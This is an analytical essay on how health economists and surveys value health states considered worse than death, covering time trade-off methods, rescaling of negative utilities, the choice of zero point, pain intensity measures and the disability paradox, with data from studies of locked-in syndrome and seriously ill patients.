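The question has the same form as a standard gamble for a state worse than death, with oblivion as the safe option. If oblivion is worth 0 and heaven 1, a person who needs a 50 per cent chance of heaven to accept the gamble values hell at −1, and one who needs 90 per cent values it at −9. Of the 1,090 people who took the survey, 320 (29 per cent) would accept the gamble only if heaven was certain, and 69 (6 per cent) would accept it even if hell was certain. Others gave answers across the whole range between.

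Taken literally, the 320 people put no finite value on hell, because no chance of heaven short of certainty would compensate them for the risk. Even one such answer makes the average utility meaningless, so an analyst must use the median or another measure that extreme answers can't dominate. The 69 people at the other end valued hell at 0 or more, meaning they considered it no worse than oblivion.

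Some of the 69 may have misunderstood. Alexander found that the answers fitted his predictions slightly better when he left out everyone who answered below 50 per cent, as one would expect if some people had given their numbers the wrong way round. One reader took 0 per cent to mean being completely unsure where they would go. But others confirmed in the comments that they had understood the question and meant their answer. One said that they feared death because it ends sentience, and that they could perhaps live with pushing a stone uphill for ever.

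The survey didn't define hell, which made a large difference. One reader would have accepted a 60 per cent chance of heaven if the alternative was one of the milder hells, but wanted a chance close to 100 per cent for the worst ones. The first answer implies a value of −1.5 for hell, and the second a value below about −99. Some religious respondents also preferred a world in which God exists, whatever happened to them in it.

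Heaven is also much better than full health, so it can't be scored as 1 on the QALY scale. If a year in heaven were worth ten years in full health, a person who needed a 50 per cent chance of heaven to accept the gamble would be giving hell a badness weight of 10 rather than 1. The respondents were volunteers who read one blog, and many were familiar with utilitarian philosophy, so their answers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

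Alexander's other questions give some idea of how stable such attitudes are. He asked whether people would rather die painlessly now or work sixteen hours a day as a McDonald's cashier for the rest of their lives, and whether they would choose ten happy years or a long, mostly unhappy life to the age of 120. People who preferred death in one case were more likely to prefer it in the others, but the correlations were weak. Happier people were slightly more willing to accept suffering to avoid oblivion. People's views on whether it is good to create new beings were almost unrelated to these choices about their own lives, which is a reason not to infer one from the other.

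A similar gamble has appeared in online discussions of advanced AI. A superintelligent system offers a person a choice between ceasing to exist and taking a 98 per cent chance of billions of years of joy with a 2 per cent chance of billions of years of suffering. Someone who finds the two options equally good values a year of the suffering at −49, if a year of the joy counts as 1 and not existing counts as 0. If they were indifferent at a 0.5 per cent risk instead, the value would be −199. The person who proposed the gamble would accept it only if the risk were extremely close to zero. The odds are part of the thought experiment, not estimates of what AI will do. One reader objected that people can't grasp such long periods, and found the chance of perpetual torture too remote to take seriously.

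The proposer also suggested a version without risk, in which a person spends one hour in a torture chamber for every 199 happy hours. If the value of a life is the sum of the values of its hours, this should be as acceptable as a 0.5 per cent risk of a life of torture. Someone who would accept the version without risk but refuse the gamble may be reacting to the risk, or may think that an hour of torture is worse when no happy hours will follow.

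## Why the numbers below zero are disputed

In Britain's three value sets, the worst EQ-5D profile scores between −0.285 and −0.594, but individual answers in the MVH interviews went as low as −39. Much of that difference comes from researchers' decisions about which answers to allow and how to average them. Researchers also disagree about where zero lies, and about how far survey answers about ten years of illness apply to states that last longer or hurt more.

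### How low an answer can go

The lowest possible score in the MVH study depended on the researchers' choice of time unit, as Devlin, Buckingham and colleagues (2010) point out in *A comparison of alternative variants of the lead and lag time TTO*. The shortest period a respondent could trade was three months, so the most extreme answer was 9.75 healthy years in return for a quarter of a year in the bad state, which gives a score of −9.75/0.25 = −39. With six-month steps, the lowest possible score would have been −19.

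If nine people value a state at 0.2 and one person values it at −39, the mean is −3.72, a value none of them gave. Craig and Busschbach (2009), in *The episodic random utility model unifies time trade-off and discrete choice approaches*, reanalysed the MVH interviews and found unadjusted means as low as −9 for some states.

Paul Dolan, who produced the original UK value set, dealt with this by replacing −x/(10 − x) with −x/10, where x is the number of healthy years the respondent wants as compensation. Shaw and colleagues, who produced a value set for the United States, divided every negative answer by 39 instead. Both methods keep all values at or above −1, but they can give very different values for the same answer.

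| Healthy years wanted (x) | Years in the bad state | Original value | Dolan's rescaling | Shaw's rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.04 |
| 8 | 2 | −4 | −0.8 | −0.10 |
| 9.75 | 0.25 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 |

A limit of −1 makes the negative half of the scale as long as the positive half, but Craig and Busschbach note that no theory of utility supports it. Rescaled values also no longer describe trades that respondents would accept. Someone whose original value is −1.5 wants eighteen healthy months in exchange for each year in the state, but the rescaled value of −0.6 corresponds to only about seven.

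Medians can be converted back to the original scale because Dolan's rescaling keeps the answers in the same order. Devlin and colleagues give the rescaled MVH median for 33333, the worst profile in the three-level questionnaire, as −0.65. Undoing the rescaling gives −6.5/3.5, or about −1.9. The middle respondent's badness weight was therefore about three times the 0.594 in the published value set.

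Craig and Busschbach propose replacing the mean with the single value that best fits all the answers, where an answer counts for more the longer the respondent would spend in the state. Suppose one respondent wants 9.75 healthy years in exchange for a quarter-year in the state, and another wants five healthy years for five years in it. Their answers imply values of −39 and −1, which average −20, but this method gives about −1.1. Applied to the MVH data, it puts the lowest state just above −0.5 instead of at −9. The drawback is that people who would endure a state only briefly, and who presumably think it the worst, hardly affect the result.

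Lead-time tasks need no rescaling, but their design sets a floor on the values people can give. The floor is −1 if the healthy lead time is as long as the illness, −2 if it is twice as long and −5 if it is five times as long. Devlin and colleagues tested whether a lower floor would capture the answers that a higher one cuts off. They interviewed 207 members of the British public, who each valued five health states with two versions of the task. The table shows the results for state 33333. The medians and means exclude people who used up all their lead time.

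| Lead time and illness | Floor | Used up all lead time | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years, then 10 | −2 | 21% | −0.61 | −0.70 |
| 10 years, then 5 | −2 | 18% | −0.80 | −0.68 |
| 5 years, then 1 | −5 | 20% | −1.50 | −1.77 |

About a fifth of respondents gave the lowest value allowed, however low the scale went. The others gave much lower values when the scale went lower, which suggests that people spread their answers over whatever range they are offered. The comparison isn't perfect, because the last version also shortened the illness to one year, but a shorter illness should be easier to bear and so raise the values.

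When respondents ran out of lead time, the interviewers offered them more of it, or a shorter illness. Most then reached a point where the two lives seemed equally good. Between 3 and 5 per cent never did, in effect refusing to spend any time in the state on any terms. The way an analyst treats these refusals can greatly change the mean value. In the version with twenty years of lead time, the mean for 33333 is −0.70 if the people who ran out are excluded, and −1.00 if the values they gave when offered more are included. Assigning an arbitrary −100 to those who still refused lowers it to −10.58. Devlin and colleagues suggest that some refusals may just mean that the respondent thinks the state is very bad, and that others may be bravado.

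Statisticians have a standard way to handle such cut-off answers. When a drug trial ends while some patients are still alive, researchers know only that those patients will die later, so they fit a curve to the deaths they have seen and extend it. Devlin and colleagues treated answers that exhausted the lead time the same way, but their estimates still depended on the floor. The estimated mean for 33333 was about −1.5 in the versions with a floor of −2, and −3.4 or −4.1, depending on the curve, in the version with a floor of −5. The Tobit model behind the 2026 UK value set also estimates what people who answered −1 would have said on a longer scale.

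Researchers disagree about what an answer of −1 means. In the rescaled MVH data it is the worst possible value, while in the 2018 England value set it means −1 or anything lower. *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) calls these judgements arbitrary and contradictory. *An overview of the time trade-off method* (Lugnér and Krabbe, 2020) reports that valuation studies using the composite method found almost no difference between the values of different states worse than death. The method can therefore show that people put two states below zero without showing which is worse.

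The available answers can also limit how far below zero a value can go. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* describes a prototype in which patients choose from seven statements about the worst EQ-5D-5L profile. The strongest is that they would "very strongly prefer" being dead. The software converts this to −0.43, so no patient can express a badness weight above 0.43, however strong their preference.

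### Where people place zero

Respondents' judgments of whether a state is better or worse than being dead depend heavily on how the question is asked. This makes the zero point hard to find, even though the task looks easier than measuring distances below zero because it requires only that one judgment.

Jakubczyk, Schneider and colleagues, in *This Dead or That Dead*, asked 361 people online about nine EQ-5D-5L states. They used six versions of the question that should be equivalent in theory, and each person saw three. Compared with the conventional time trade-off question, the lead-time question multiplied the odds that someone would rate a state worse than dead by 2.7. A version that emphasised length of life multiplied them by 1.5, and one that emphasised improvements in quality of life cut them to less than a fifth. Leaving out the immediacy of death or avoiding mention of the process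 of dying made no significant difference.

Suppose 20 per cent of people call a state worse than dead in the conventional task. Those odds ratios would change that share to 40 per cent with the lead-time question, 27 per cent with the emphasis on length of life and under 5 per cent with the emphasis on improvement. The increase to 40 per cent complicates the composite method, which switches from the conventional question to the lead-time one once a state falls below zero.

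Some people also contradict themselves within a single interview. After respondents in Devlin and colleagues' study valued 33333, interviewers asked them directly whether it was better or worse than being dead. Of the 139 who had given it a negative value, 97 said it was worse, 34 said it was the same and 8 said it was better. Another 43 had given it a positive value but then called it worse than being dead.

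The order of the years also affects the values. When Devlin and colleagues put the ten healthy years after the illness instead of before it, the share of positive values for 33333 rose from 14 to 28 per cent, perhaps because people like to get the bad years over with. But *Time to tweak the TTO* (Versteegh, Attema and colleagues, 2013) found the opposite among 5,208 Dutch people who answered online. In its longer task, values were on average 0.25 lower when the healthy years came last.

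The answers of exactly 0 that were common in some lead-time trials may not be judgements. In *Lead versus lag-time trade-off variants* (2013), Augustovski, Rey-Ares and colleagues tested 387 people in Buenos Aires with a program whose second question always offered a value of 0. Respondents could finish there by saying the two lives were about the same, and many did. In the lead-time group, the share of zeros rose from 16 per cent for the first health state to 27 per cent for the last. The researchers think people wanted to finish and didn't realise they were rating the illness as bad as being dead.

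The values also depend on the situation respondents imagine. In *Does context matter?*, Kinchin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 5,371 adults in Australia, Ireland and the UK twenty choices between two EQ-5D-5L states and immediate death. In half of the choices, respondents were asked to imagine having a terminal illness, with either three months or two years to live and either limited or adequate support. The table shows the share of the 3,125 EQ-5D-5L states valued below zero in the harshest of these scenarios.

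| | No context | Three months to live, limited support |
|---|---|---|
| **Australia** | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| **Ireland** | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| **UK** | 12.2% | 24.6% |

The share at least doubled in each country, although the descriptions of the health states were the same. The other scenarios had less consistent effects, and in Ireland the shift towards death in the harshest one fell just short of statistical significance. Still, the result suggests that people judge a state by its symptoms and also by what help they would get and how much life they have left, neither of which the EQ-5D describes.

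Beliefs about death also move the zero point. The Irish respondents were younger and more religious than the others. Only 29 per cent said religion was not at all important to them, against 44 per cent in Australia and 48 per cent in the UK. Kinchin and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain why so few states fell below zero in Ireland. *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, which analysed an earlier Irish valuation study, found that attitudes and beliefs significantly affect where people place "dead" on the scale. It concluded that a value set may go out of date as a society's views change, and may not suit a country with different views. Values can also depend on whom respondents imagine in the health state. Shah, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2020), in *Anchoring Latent Scale Values for the EQ-5D-Y at 0 = Dead*, found that the worst state tended to have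 a negative value when respondents imagined an adult in it, but a value closer to zero when they imagined a child.

The scale is uneven near zero. The MVH values jump there, and Lugnér and Krabbe report that the interviews for the England value set produced very few values between −0.5 and 0. Respondents seem to have treated "worse than dead" as a separate category and gone straight to a low number.

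A similar jump occurs at the bottom of the scale. *How is the most severe health state being valued by the general population?* reports on about 2,000 people in Singapore who rated states from two questionnaires on a visual scale. About 70 per cent considered the worst state worse than being dead. On average, people scored it 20 to 25 points below states that were only one level better on one dimension. People may react more strongly to a state when it is clearly the worst option, so values for moderate illnesses are a poor guide to values for extreme ones.

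### Whether "dead" has to be the zero point

Sampson and colleagues want to remove "dead" from valuation surveys because so much besides health affects where people place it. They trace its use to early health indices, such as one from 1970 that counted death as a complete loss of function. In 1972 George Torrance and colleagues kept death at 0 for convenience and called the choice arbitrary. Any two states can fix the scale. A treatment's benefit is the difference between two values, and moving the zero point doesn't change which differences are larger. A dead person would still have 0 QALYs, since they would have no years to multiply. Possible replacements include unconsciousness, sleep and the worst state the questionnaire can describe.

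They also doubt that being dead is a state of health. A dead person cannot do anything and feels no pain or anxiety, which in EQ-5D terms is the profile 55511. Value sets often give this profile a value above zero, although the scale sets "dead" at zero. They repeated the case against anchoring at "dead" in *Is anchoring at 'dead' a theoretical requirement for health state valuation?* (2024).

Bram Roudijk and colleagues disagree. They argue that because all states are equally good if they last for no time, QALYs need a true zero, and being dead supplies it. *A Norwegian 15D value algorithm* takes the same side and values the worst state in the 15D questionnaire directly against being dead. Sampson and colleagues reply that Roudijk's argument shows only that the dead accumulate no QALYs, not where "dead" belongs on a scale of quality of life.

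That reply works for treatments that leave the length of life unchanged, but not for those that extend it. Suppose the worst state has a value of −0.5 on a scale where dead is 0 and full health is 1. Moving someone from the worst state to full health for a year gains 1.5 QALYs, and giving someone an extra year in full health gains 1. If the worst state becomes the new 0 and full health stays at 1, both gain 1 QALY. Keeping someone alive in the worst state for another year then counts as neither a gain nor a loss, where before it lost half a QALY. So the choice of zero affects how much an extra year of life is worth relative to an improvement in its quality.

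Some people would welcome the last of these changes. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects that when a state has a negative value, extending the life of someone in it counts as a loss. This is a moral objection to how health services use the values, and it doesn't show that people are wrong when they say they would rather die than live in some state.

A scale that leaves out "dead" can't be used to judge whether a miserable life is better or worse than none. *Happy with Your Capabilities?* gives the example of ICECAP, a measure of what people are able to do and be. ICECAP runs from the worst state it can describe to the best, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear where "dead" would fall. The ranking of states is more secure than the zero point. *The Impact of Different DCE-Based Approaches When Anchoring Utility Scores* compared four methods of placing "dead" at 0 using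 the same choice data. The four methods gave deductions of different sizes but ranked the EQ-5D states in the same order.

### States that become unbearable with time

A person might put up with a month of severe pain but prefer death to ten years of it. Their maximal endurable time is the longest they would want to go on living in a given state, an idea that Devlin and colleagues credit to Sutherland and colleagues (1982). This idea conflicts with the QALY's assumption that each year in a state has the same value. If a task that asks about ten years of the pain gives it a utility of −0.6, the QALY formula counts every month as a loss of 0.05 QALYs. It therefore predicts that the person would rather die than endure even one month.

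The average can also hide how bad the later years are. A utility of −0.6 over ten years totals −6. If the first year was worth 0.3 to the person, the other nine must average −0.7. Someone who expects each year to be worse than the last would give the state an even lower value if it lasted thirty years.

Of Devlin and colleagues' respondents, 82 per cent agreed that a very poor state can get harder to cope with over time. But 37 per cent agreed that one can get used to it, so some must have agreed with both. Almost half said they had allowed for possible treatment or relief when valuing very poor states, as did just over half of the respondents in Buenos Aires. People who expect relief will probably rate a state as less bad than they would if nothing could end it. That is a reason to think surveys underestimate how bad it would be to live in misery under a regime that nobody can remove.

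Duration also changes which problems people fear most. In the study by Versteegh and colleagues, pain lowered values more than anxiety and depression did when the illness lasted five years, but less when it lasted ten. Wording can also affect values. *Conducting a Time Trade-Off Study Alongside a Clinical Trial* describes a study that needed a state that was bad but still better than death. The first draft of that state included "chronic pain" with no relief, and many people in the pilot considered it worse than being dead. The researchers changed the term to "severe pain", partly because "chronic" suggested that the pain would last, and also made the description milder.

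### Pain beyond the top of the scale

The highest level of pain in the EQ-5D-5L is "extreme", so someone with a badly slipped disc and someone under torture could both tick that box. A torture victim who can still walk, wash and dress would get a higher utility than the worst profile, 55555, because three of the five questions are about what people can do. Survey respondents who value 55555 are probably thinking of a terrible illness, so its badness weight is likely to be too low for the worst things that one person can do to another.

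The size of the underestimate depends on how widely pain varies. If researchers treat ratings from 0 to 10 as amounts, an experience rated 10 is ten times as intense as one rated 1. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) proposes that the true range is far wider, with a few experiences much more intense than the rest. An earlier Qualia Research Institute essay, *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, argues that people compress this range when they report it, so that each step up the scale multiplies the intensity. If each point doubled the intensity, a pain rated 10 would be 512 times as intense as a pain rated 1.

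The evidence for this is thin. The essay relies on people's descriptions of intense experiences, on what the designers of pain scales wrote about their scales, and on a small pilot study. It also points out that brain activity follows a similar pattern, with a few very large bursts, but that doesn't show that felt pain does the same. Even a reliable measure of intensity wouldn't settle the badness weight, because a person could consider one pain a hundred times as intense as another without wanting a hundred times as many healthy years to make up for it.

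The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) counts how long extreme pain lasts instead of assigning it a size. It proposes two measures, based on people's ratings of their own suffering from 0 to 10. One adds up years spent at 7 or above ("severe" suffering), and the other adds up days spent at 9 or above ("extreme" suffering). In a pilot survey from September 2024 to March 2025, 485 people chose the conditions that had caused them the most suffering and estimated how long they had spent at each level over a year. OPIS recruited some of them through patient support groups, so they don't represent the public or even the typical patient.

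The 45 people who gave usable answers about cluster headache, which causes repeated attacks of excruciating pain, reported an average of 112 days of extreme suffering a year. An earlier estimate, based on how often attacks occur and how painful they are, was about one day. The survey also covered fear and distress between attacks, which explains part of the difference. But OPIS calculated that three hours of severe attacks a day, for three months a year in most patients and all year in the rest, would average only about 17 days a year. It concluded that people had probably overstated the time several-fold by counting whole stretches of the year as extreme.

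Asking people how they feel at the moment has the opposite problem. Of the 42 respondents who still had cluster headaches and ranked them as their main source of suffering, four rated their suffering at 9 or 10 as they filled in the form, but few people could complete a survey during a severe attack. A 9 also may not mean the same thing to everyone. Thirteen people with severe tinnitus, a constant ringing in the ears, reported 119 days of extreme suffering a year, slightly more than the cluster headache patients.

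OPIS suggests defining 10, the top of the scale, as "literally unbearable", the point at which suffering overrides the will to go on living. A 10 would then mean a state worse than death, at least while the suffering lasts. But a count of days at that level doesn't show how many good days would make up for them, so it can't supply a badness weight. People may also rate their lives as a whole quite differently from their worst hours. The 42 cluster headache patients in the survey rated their life satisfaction 5.5 out of 10 on average, higher than the 4.8 for all respondents.

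## Why people in a condition often rate it higher than outsiders

Most people whose answers go into a value set have never lived in the states they are valuing. People who do live in them often rate them more favourably. *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) examined the finding that many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life when outsiders expect a poor one. If outsiders misjudge these lives, surveys of the public may place some states too far below zero, or below zero when they belong above it.

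Albrecht and Devlieger conducted semi-structured interviews with 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent. Whether people were content or not, they linked quality of life to a balance of body, mind and spirit and to good relationships. Interviews like these are better for finding out why people feel as they do than for estimating how many feel that way.

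Outsiders can expect a much lower quality of life than people with a condition report. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a 1994 study of people paralysed by an injury high on the spinal cord, 86 per cent of whom rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17 per cent of the emergency staff who treat such injuries thought they would give that rating if they were paralysed in the same way. Gill compiled this list of findings with Not Dead Yet, a disability group that opposes assisted suicide, so it presents selected evidence for one side.

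### Lives that outsiders rate near or below zero

Locked-in syndrome is among the most severe disabilities a conscious person can have. It usually follows a brainstem stroke and leaves the person awake and mentally intact but unable to speak or move their limbs. Many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down.

In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of the French association for people with locked-in syndrome. Ninety-one (54 per cent) replied, and 65 answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. They rated their well-being on a scale from +5, as good as the best period of their life before the stroke, to −5, as bad as the worst period they had ever known. The researchers classed the 47 people (72 per cent) who gave a rating of 0 or higher as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4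 among the other 18. Only four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

Respondents had lived with the condition for a median of eight years, and many had recovered to some degree. Just over half could speak a little, and 70 per cent could move a limb to some extent. Only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they considered important, but 82 per cent were comfortable with their personal relationships.

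A rating of 0 means halfway between the best and worst times of one's life, which could be well above or below the zero of the utility scale, where life is no better than being dead. Bruno and colleagues accept that the answers about resuscitation also make the reports of happiness harder to interpret. Overall, 58 per cent did not want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and only about half of the happy group wanted to be revived. However, a person might enjoy their present life and still refuse resuscitation, for instance because they fear surviving with brain damage.

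The missing answers matter more, because the happy share of the 168 could be anywhere from 28 per cent, if everyone left out of the analysis was unhappy, to 89 per cent, if they were all happy. The true share is probably below the published 72 per cent, since people who replied but skipped the well-being questions were in more pain than those who answered them. Respondents also needed a helper to record their answers, which may have discouraged complaints.

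In *People in states worse than dead according to the EQ-5D UK value set*, Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) identified people by their health score rather than by diagnosis. They posted questionnaires to 10,000 people aged 65 and over in two Swedish municipalities. The response rate was 66.5 per cent, and 6,611 replies were usable. Using the older UK value set, the researchers found that 115 people (1.8 per cent) scored below zero.

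About 45 per cent of the 115 said they were happy or fairly happy, and 46 per cent called their life quite satisfactory or better. On a scale from 0 to 10, about a third were fairly to very satisfied, and fewer than 15 per cent were very dissatisfied. The paper's full title includes the question of whether these people would rather be dead, but none of the well-being questions reported in the paper covered that. Someone can be unhappy and still want to live, so even the unhappy majority may have considered their lives better than death. Bernfort and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the gap would require using a method such as time trade-off with the people themselves.

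The study's value set may explain some of the mismatch. It puts many more health states below zero than the newest UK set does, so some of the 115 people it scored below zero might score above zero on the newer set. Those 115 did give worse answers about their lives than the other respondents, which suggests that the set roughly identified who was worse off but scored them too low. But the survey may have missed some of the people in the worst health, because response rates were lower among women and the oldest people, the groups in which negative scores were most common.

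### Seriously ill people who imagine getting worse

People who are ill can also take a bleak view of conditions they don't have. Between July 2015 and March 2016, the physician Emily Rubin and her colleagues asked 180 patients in a Philadelphia hospital to compare ten conditions with death. The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that the patients were at least 60 and had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. None had a recorded limit on life-sustaining treatment, so doctors would by default have tried to keep them alive.

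The table combines the results reported in Quartz's *Four things dying people agree are as bad as or worse than death*, Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*, and *Worse than death?* by the palliative care physician Ross Albert (2016).

| Condition | Patients who rated it equal to or worse than death |
|---|---|
| **Bowel and bladder incontinence** | Almost 70% |
| **Relying on a breathing machine** | Almost 70% |
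| **Being unable to get out of bed** | Over 60% |
| **Relying on a feeding tube** | Over 55% |
| **Being confused all the time** | Over half |
| **Needing care all the time** | Over half |
| **Living in a nursing home** | Under half |
| **Constant moderate pain** | Under 15% |
| **Being at home all day** | Under 15% |
| **Using a wheelchair** | Under 15% |

People with locked-in syndrome need constant care and often live with several of these conditions at once, yet few in the French survey wanted to die. The two results are compatible because, as Rubin explains in CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, most of her patients were not in the conditions they rated. They were ill, but they were imagining someone else's situation or their own possible future, much as members of the public do in a valuation survey.

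Rubin gives two further reasons not to take the answers literally. Naming a single problem makes people concentrate on it and forget the rest of life, and patients may have pictured very different things, since incontinence can be an isolated nuisance or part of a general decline. The answer scale also had three grades for conditions better than death but only one for those worse, so it can't show how much worse than death anyone considered a condition.

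Some people fear what an illness would do to their relationships more than its symptoms. The 29 seriously ill older people interviewed at home in one study (SAGE Palliative Medicine, 2022) most often associated states equal to or worse than death with being a burden on loved ones and being unable to maintain human connections. This may help explain the French result, since most of the locked-in respondents had kept relationships they were comfortable with.

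It is also unclear how firmly people hold such views. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients with Permanent Loss of Cognitive Capacities?* (Golan and Marcus, 2012) discusses a study of 341 people in Seattle. In 71 cases, a participant rated a state worse than death but wanted life-sustaining treatment in it. When interviewers pointed this out, participants changed their minds about the treatment almost two-thirds of the time and changed the rating in 23 per cent of cases. Golan and Marcus suggest that "worse than death" may be an impression with no practical consequences. But participants gave up the treatment more often than they changed the rating, so many of them probably meant the rating.

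A rating of an imagined state records what someone expects or fears. It doesn't show that anyone's life is not worth living, whether or not they are in that state.

### Why the ratings differ

One explanation is that outsiders think about the loss and overlook what comes after it. Someone who imagines being paralysed is likely to picture becoming paralysed, with the shock and grief that involves. They are less likely to picture an ordinary afternoon five years later, when most of their attention would be on something else. Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson explored the discrepancy between the two groups' ratings in a 2003 commentary, which Brazier (2005) reviews in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*.

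Someone who has lived with a condition for a while may have changed a good deal about how they live. In *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014), an extract published by The Dish, the sociologist Tom Shakespeare distinguishes several kinds of change. People find another way of doing the same thing, such as wheeling instead of walking. They also revise what they expect of themselves, so that half a mile becomes a good outing for someone who once would have wanted ten. And they may come to value other things.

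If outsiders rate a condition lower because they don't know that people adapt to it, telling them should change their answers. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier experiments in which this information changed people's time trade-off answers. In the paper's own survey, 4,008 people in Britain and the United States chose between a happy life in poor physical health and an unhappy life in excellent health, with the same life expectancy. A random half first read that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives, which made them slightly more likely to choose the happy life. Participants' own health mattered much more, with those in poorer health more likely to choose the happy life.

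The small effect is weak evidence against the first explanation, that outsiders wrongly predict whether illness would make them miserable. Participants didn't have to make that prediction, because the choice already specified that the person in poor health was happy. Across the whole sample, participants chose the healthy but unhappy life roughly half the time, which shows that people care about health for reasons besides happiness. Some of the gap between patients and the public may therefore reflect a difference in what they value, not a mistake by either group.

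Patients may also use the rating scale differently. A person who has lived with a severe illness for years might call their life "good" and mean good for someone in their position. *It must be awful for them* reports that raters' own health also influences how they distinguish between conditions of differing severity. A healthy person may think being paralysed on one side is about as terrible with speech as without it, while a stroke patient who can still talk to their family would see a large difference.

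To limit this problem, Bruno and colleagues chose a scale on which respondents compared the present with the best and worst periods of their own lives, not with other patients. This method has its own bias, because people who become paralysed may remember the past as happier than it was and so rate the present lower. The researchers also mention that some authors think disabled people's answers should be taken at face value and that there is no paradox to explain.

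*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS who use feeding tubes, argues that when people are asked about their quality of life, they describe the good things they still experience. On this account, they treat their disability as a fact of life and don't add up the good and bad sides of their lives. If so, a favourable answer shows that the person's life has good in it, but not how much bad it also contains.

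High ratings are harder to interpret when people have settled for less. A wheelchair user who takes up a new sport has gained something that an outsider would also recognise as good. Someone who no longer remembers being free of pain may give the same high rating even though their life hasn't improved. Both have adapted in the sense that their ratings have gone up, and researchers can't distinguish the two cases using ratings alone.

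### What happens to the same people over time

In the French survey, people who had been locked in for longer were happier. People may adapt over time, or, as Bruno and colleagues point out, unhappy patients may die sooner, perhaps because doctors treat their complications less vigorously. The survey compared people at a single moment, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Panel surveys avoid part of this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly. Two nationally representative panels, with 39,987 and 27,406 participants, included 679 and 272 people who acquired a long-term disability. Researchers followed the larger of these two groups for an average of about seven years before the disability began and seven years after. Happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little afterward.

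Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, applied a different statistical model to one of the same panels and found more adaptation. They estimated that people recover roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the lost well-being, depending on how severe the disability is. If becoming disabled first lowered someone's well-being by two points on a ten-point scale, they would regain between 0.6 and 1 point. Neither analysis found complete adaptation.

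If people lower their standards over time, their ratings will rise even when their lives stay the same, and the panels would show more recovery than really took place. Lowered standards therefore can't explain why recovery was so limited. Panels can still miss the worst-off, because people who die or become too ill to answer drop out.

*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes how researchers questioned 39 people with locked-in syndrome in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly 75 per cent reported a stable or improved quality of life, and the degree of physical disability in 2007 didn't predict quality of life six years later. This makes it less likely that the good ratings reflected a passing mood, although only survivors could answer the second time.

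The disability paradox can hold even if people adapt only partly to a disability. Someone whose life satisfaction falls from 8 to 6 after an accident is worse off than before, but may still be much better off than a stranger would guess. The panel studies measure the change in people's own satisfaction over time, not the gap between their ratings and outsiders' expectations. A lasting drop in happiness also doesn't show that a life has become worse than death.

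Circumstances also affect how people fare. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian study, cites earlier work in which people who became disabled when young or old had steeper declines than those who became disabled in mid-life. It also mentions Koch's suggestion that social support, money, outlook and ways of coping could explain the paradox. If he is right, how good a life someone has with a given disability could depend on where they live.

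### Whose values should count

Health services have to decide whether to use ratings from people with a condition or from the general public. Britain and most other European countries use the public's ratings. In 1996 an American expert panel on cost-effectiveness recommended the same for decisions about resources. Bernfort and colleagues give the usual argument that taxpayers pay for health care, so their preferences should guide how the money is spent. Sweden prefers ratings from people with experience of the condition, on the grounds that only they know what it is like.

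The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Paul Dolan have argued for relying more directly on experience. They think how strongly people want to have or avoid a state is a poor guide to how good it is while someone lives through it. The usual reply is that experience can mislead too, because people in bad circumstances may lower their hopes until little disappoints them. A health service that relied on their ratings might see less reason to help them.

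Philosophers of disability have challenged that reply. Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability is not in itself bad for a person, though it can bring particular hardships, and that people should take disabled people's testimony seriously. Dismissing their contentment as the product of lowered hopes assumes that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. *Disability, discrimination and death* separates two questions that are easy to confuse. A person can think it is generally better to be able to walk without thinking that life in a wheelchair is worse than no life at all.

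When patients rate their condition higher than the public does, using patients' values strengthens the case for prolonging their lives but weakens the case for treating the condition. Suppose the public values a state at −0.2 and the people living in it value it at 0.4. Curing someone for a year gains 1.2 QALYs by the public's values but only 0.6 by the patients'. Keeping someone alive in the state for a year loses 0.2 QALYs by the public's values but gains 0.4 by the patients'.

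ISPOR's *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life Vary* (2014) reports that the gap depends on the health problem, so no fixed correction can turn one set of values into the other. The argument about taxpayers concerns who should control a health budget. It has little force when the question is whether a future would be worse than extinction, because that depends on how bad life would be for the people living it. Their own testimony would be the best evidence, provided they could give it freely.

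### Where the evidence from disability stops

Most of the people in these studies had lost abilities but could still find other things to do, rely on people who cared for them and, in most cases, expect to be safe. Someone under torture has none of these, and a torturer who sees a victim getting used to one kind of treatment can switch to another. People's adaptation to paralysis is therefore not evidence that they would adapt to torture.

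Pain may also interfere with adaptation itself. *A Matter of Taste?* makes this point about constant pain, fatigue and the inability to communicate, which were among the complaints of Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees. It argues that these can prevent a person from having good experiences at all, so they aren't drawbacks to weigh against the good parts of life. The low ranking of pain in Rubin's survey doesn't contradict this, since her patients were rating *moderate* pain.

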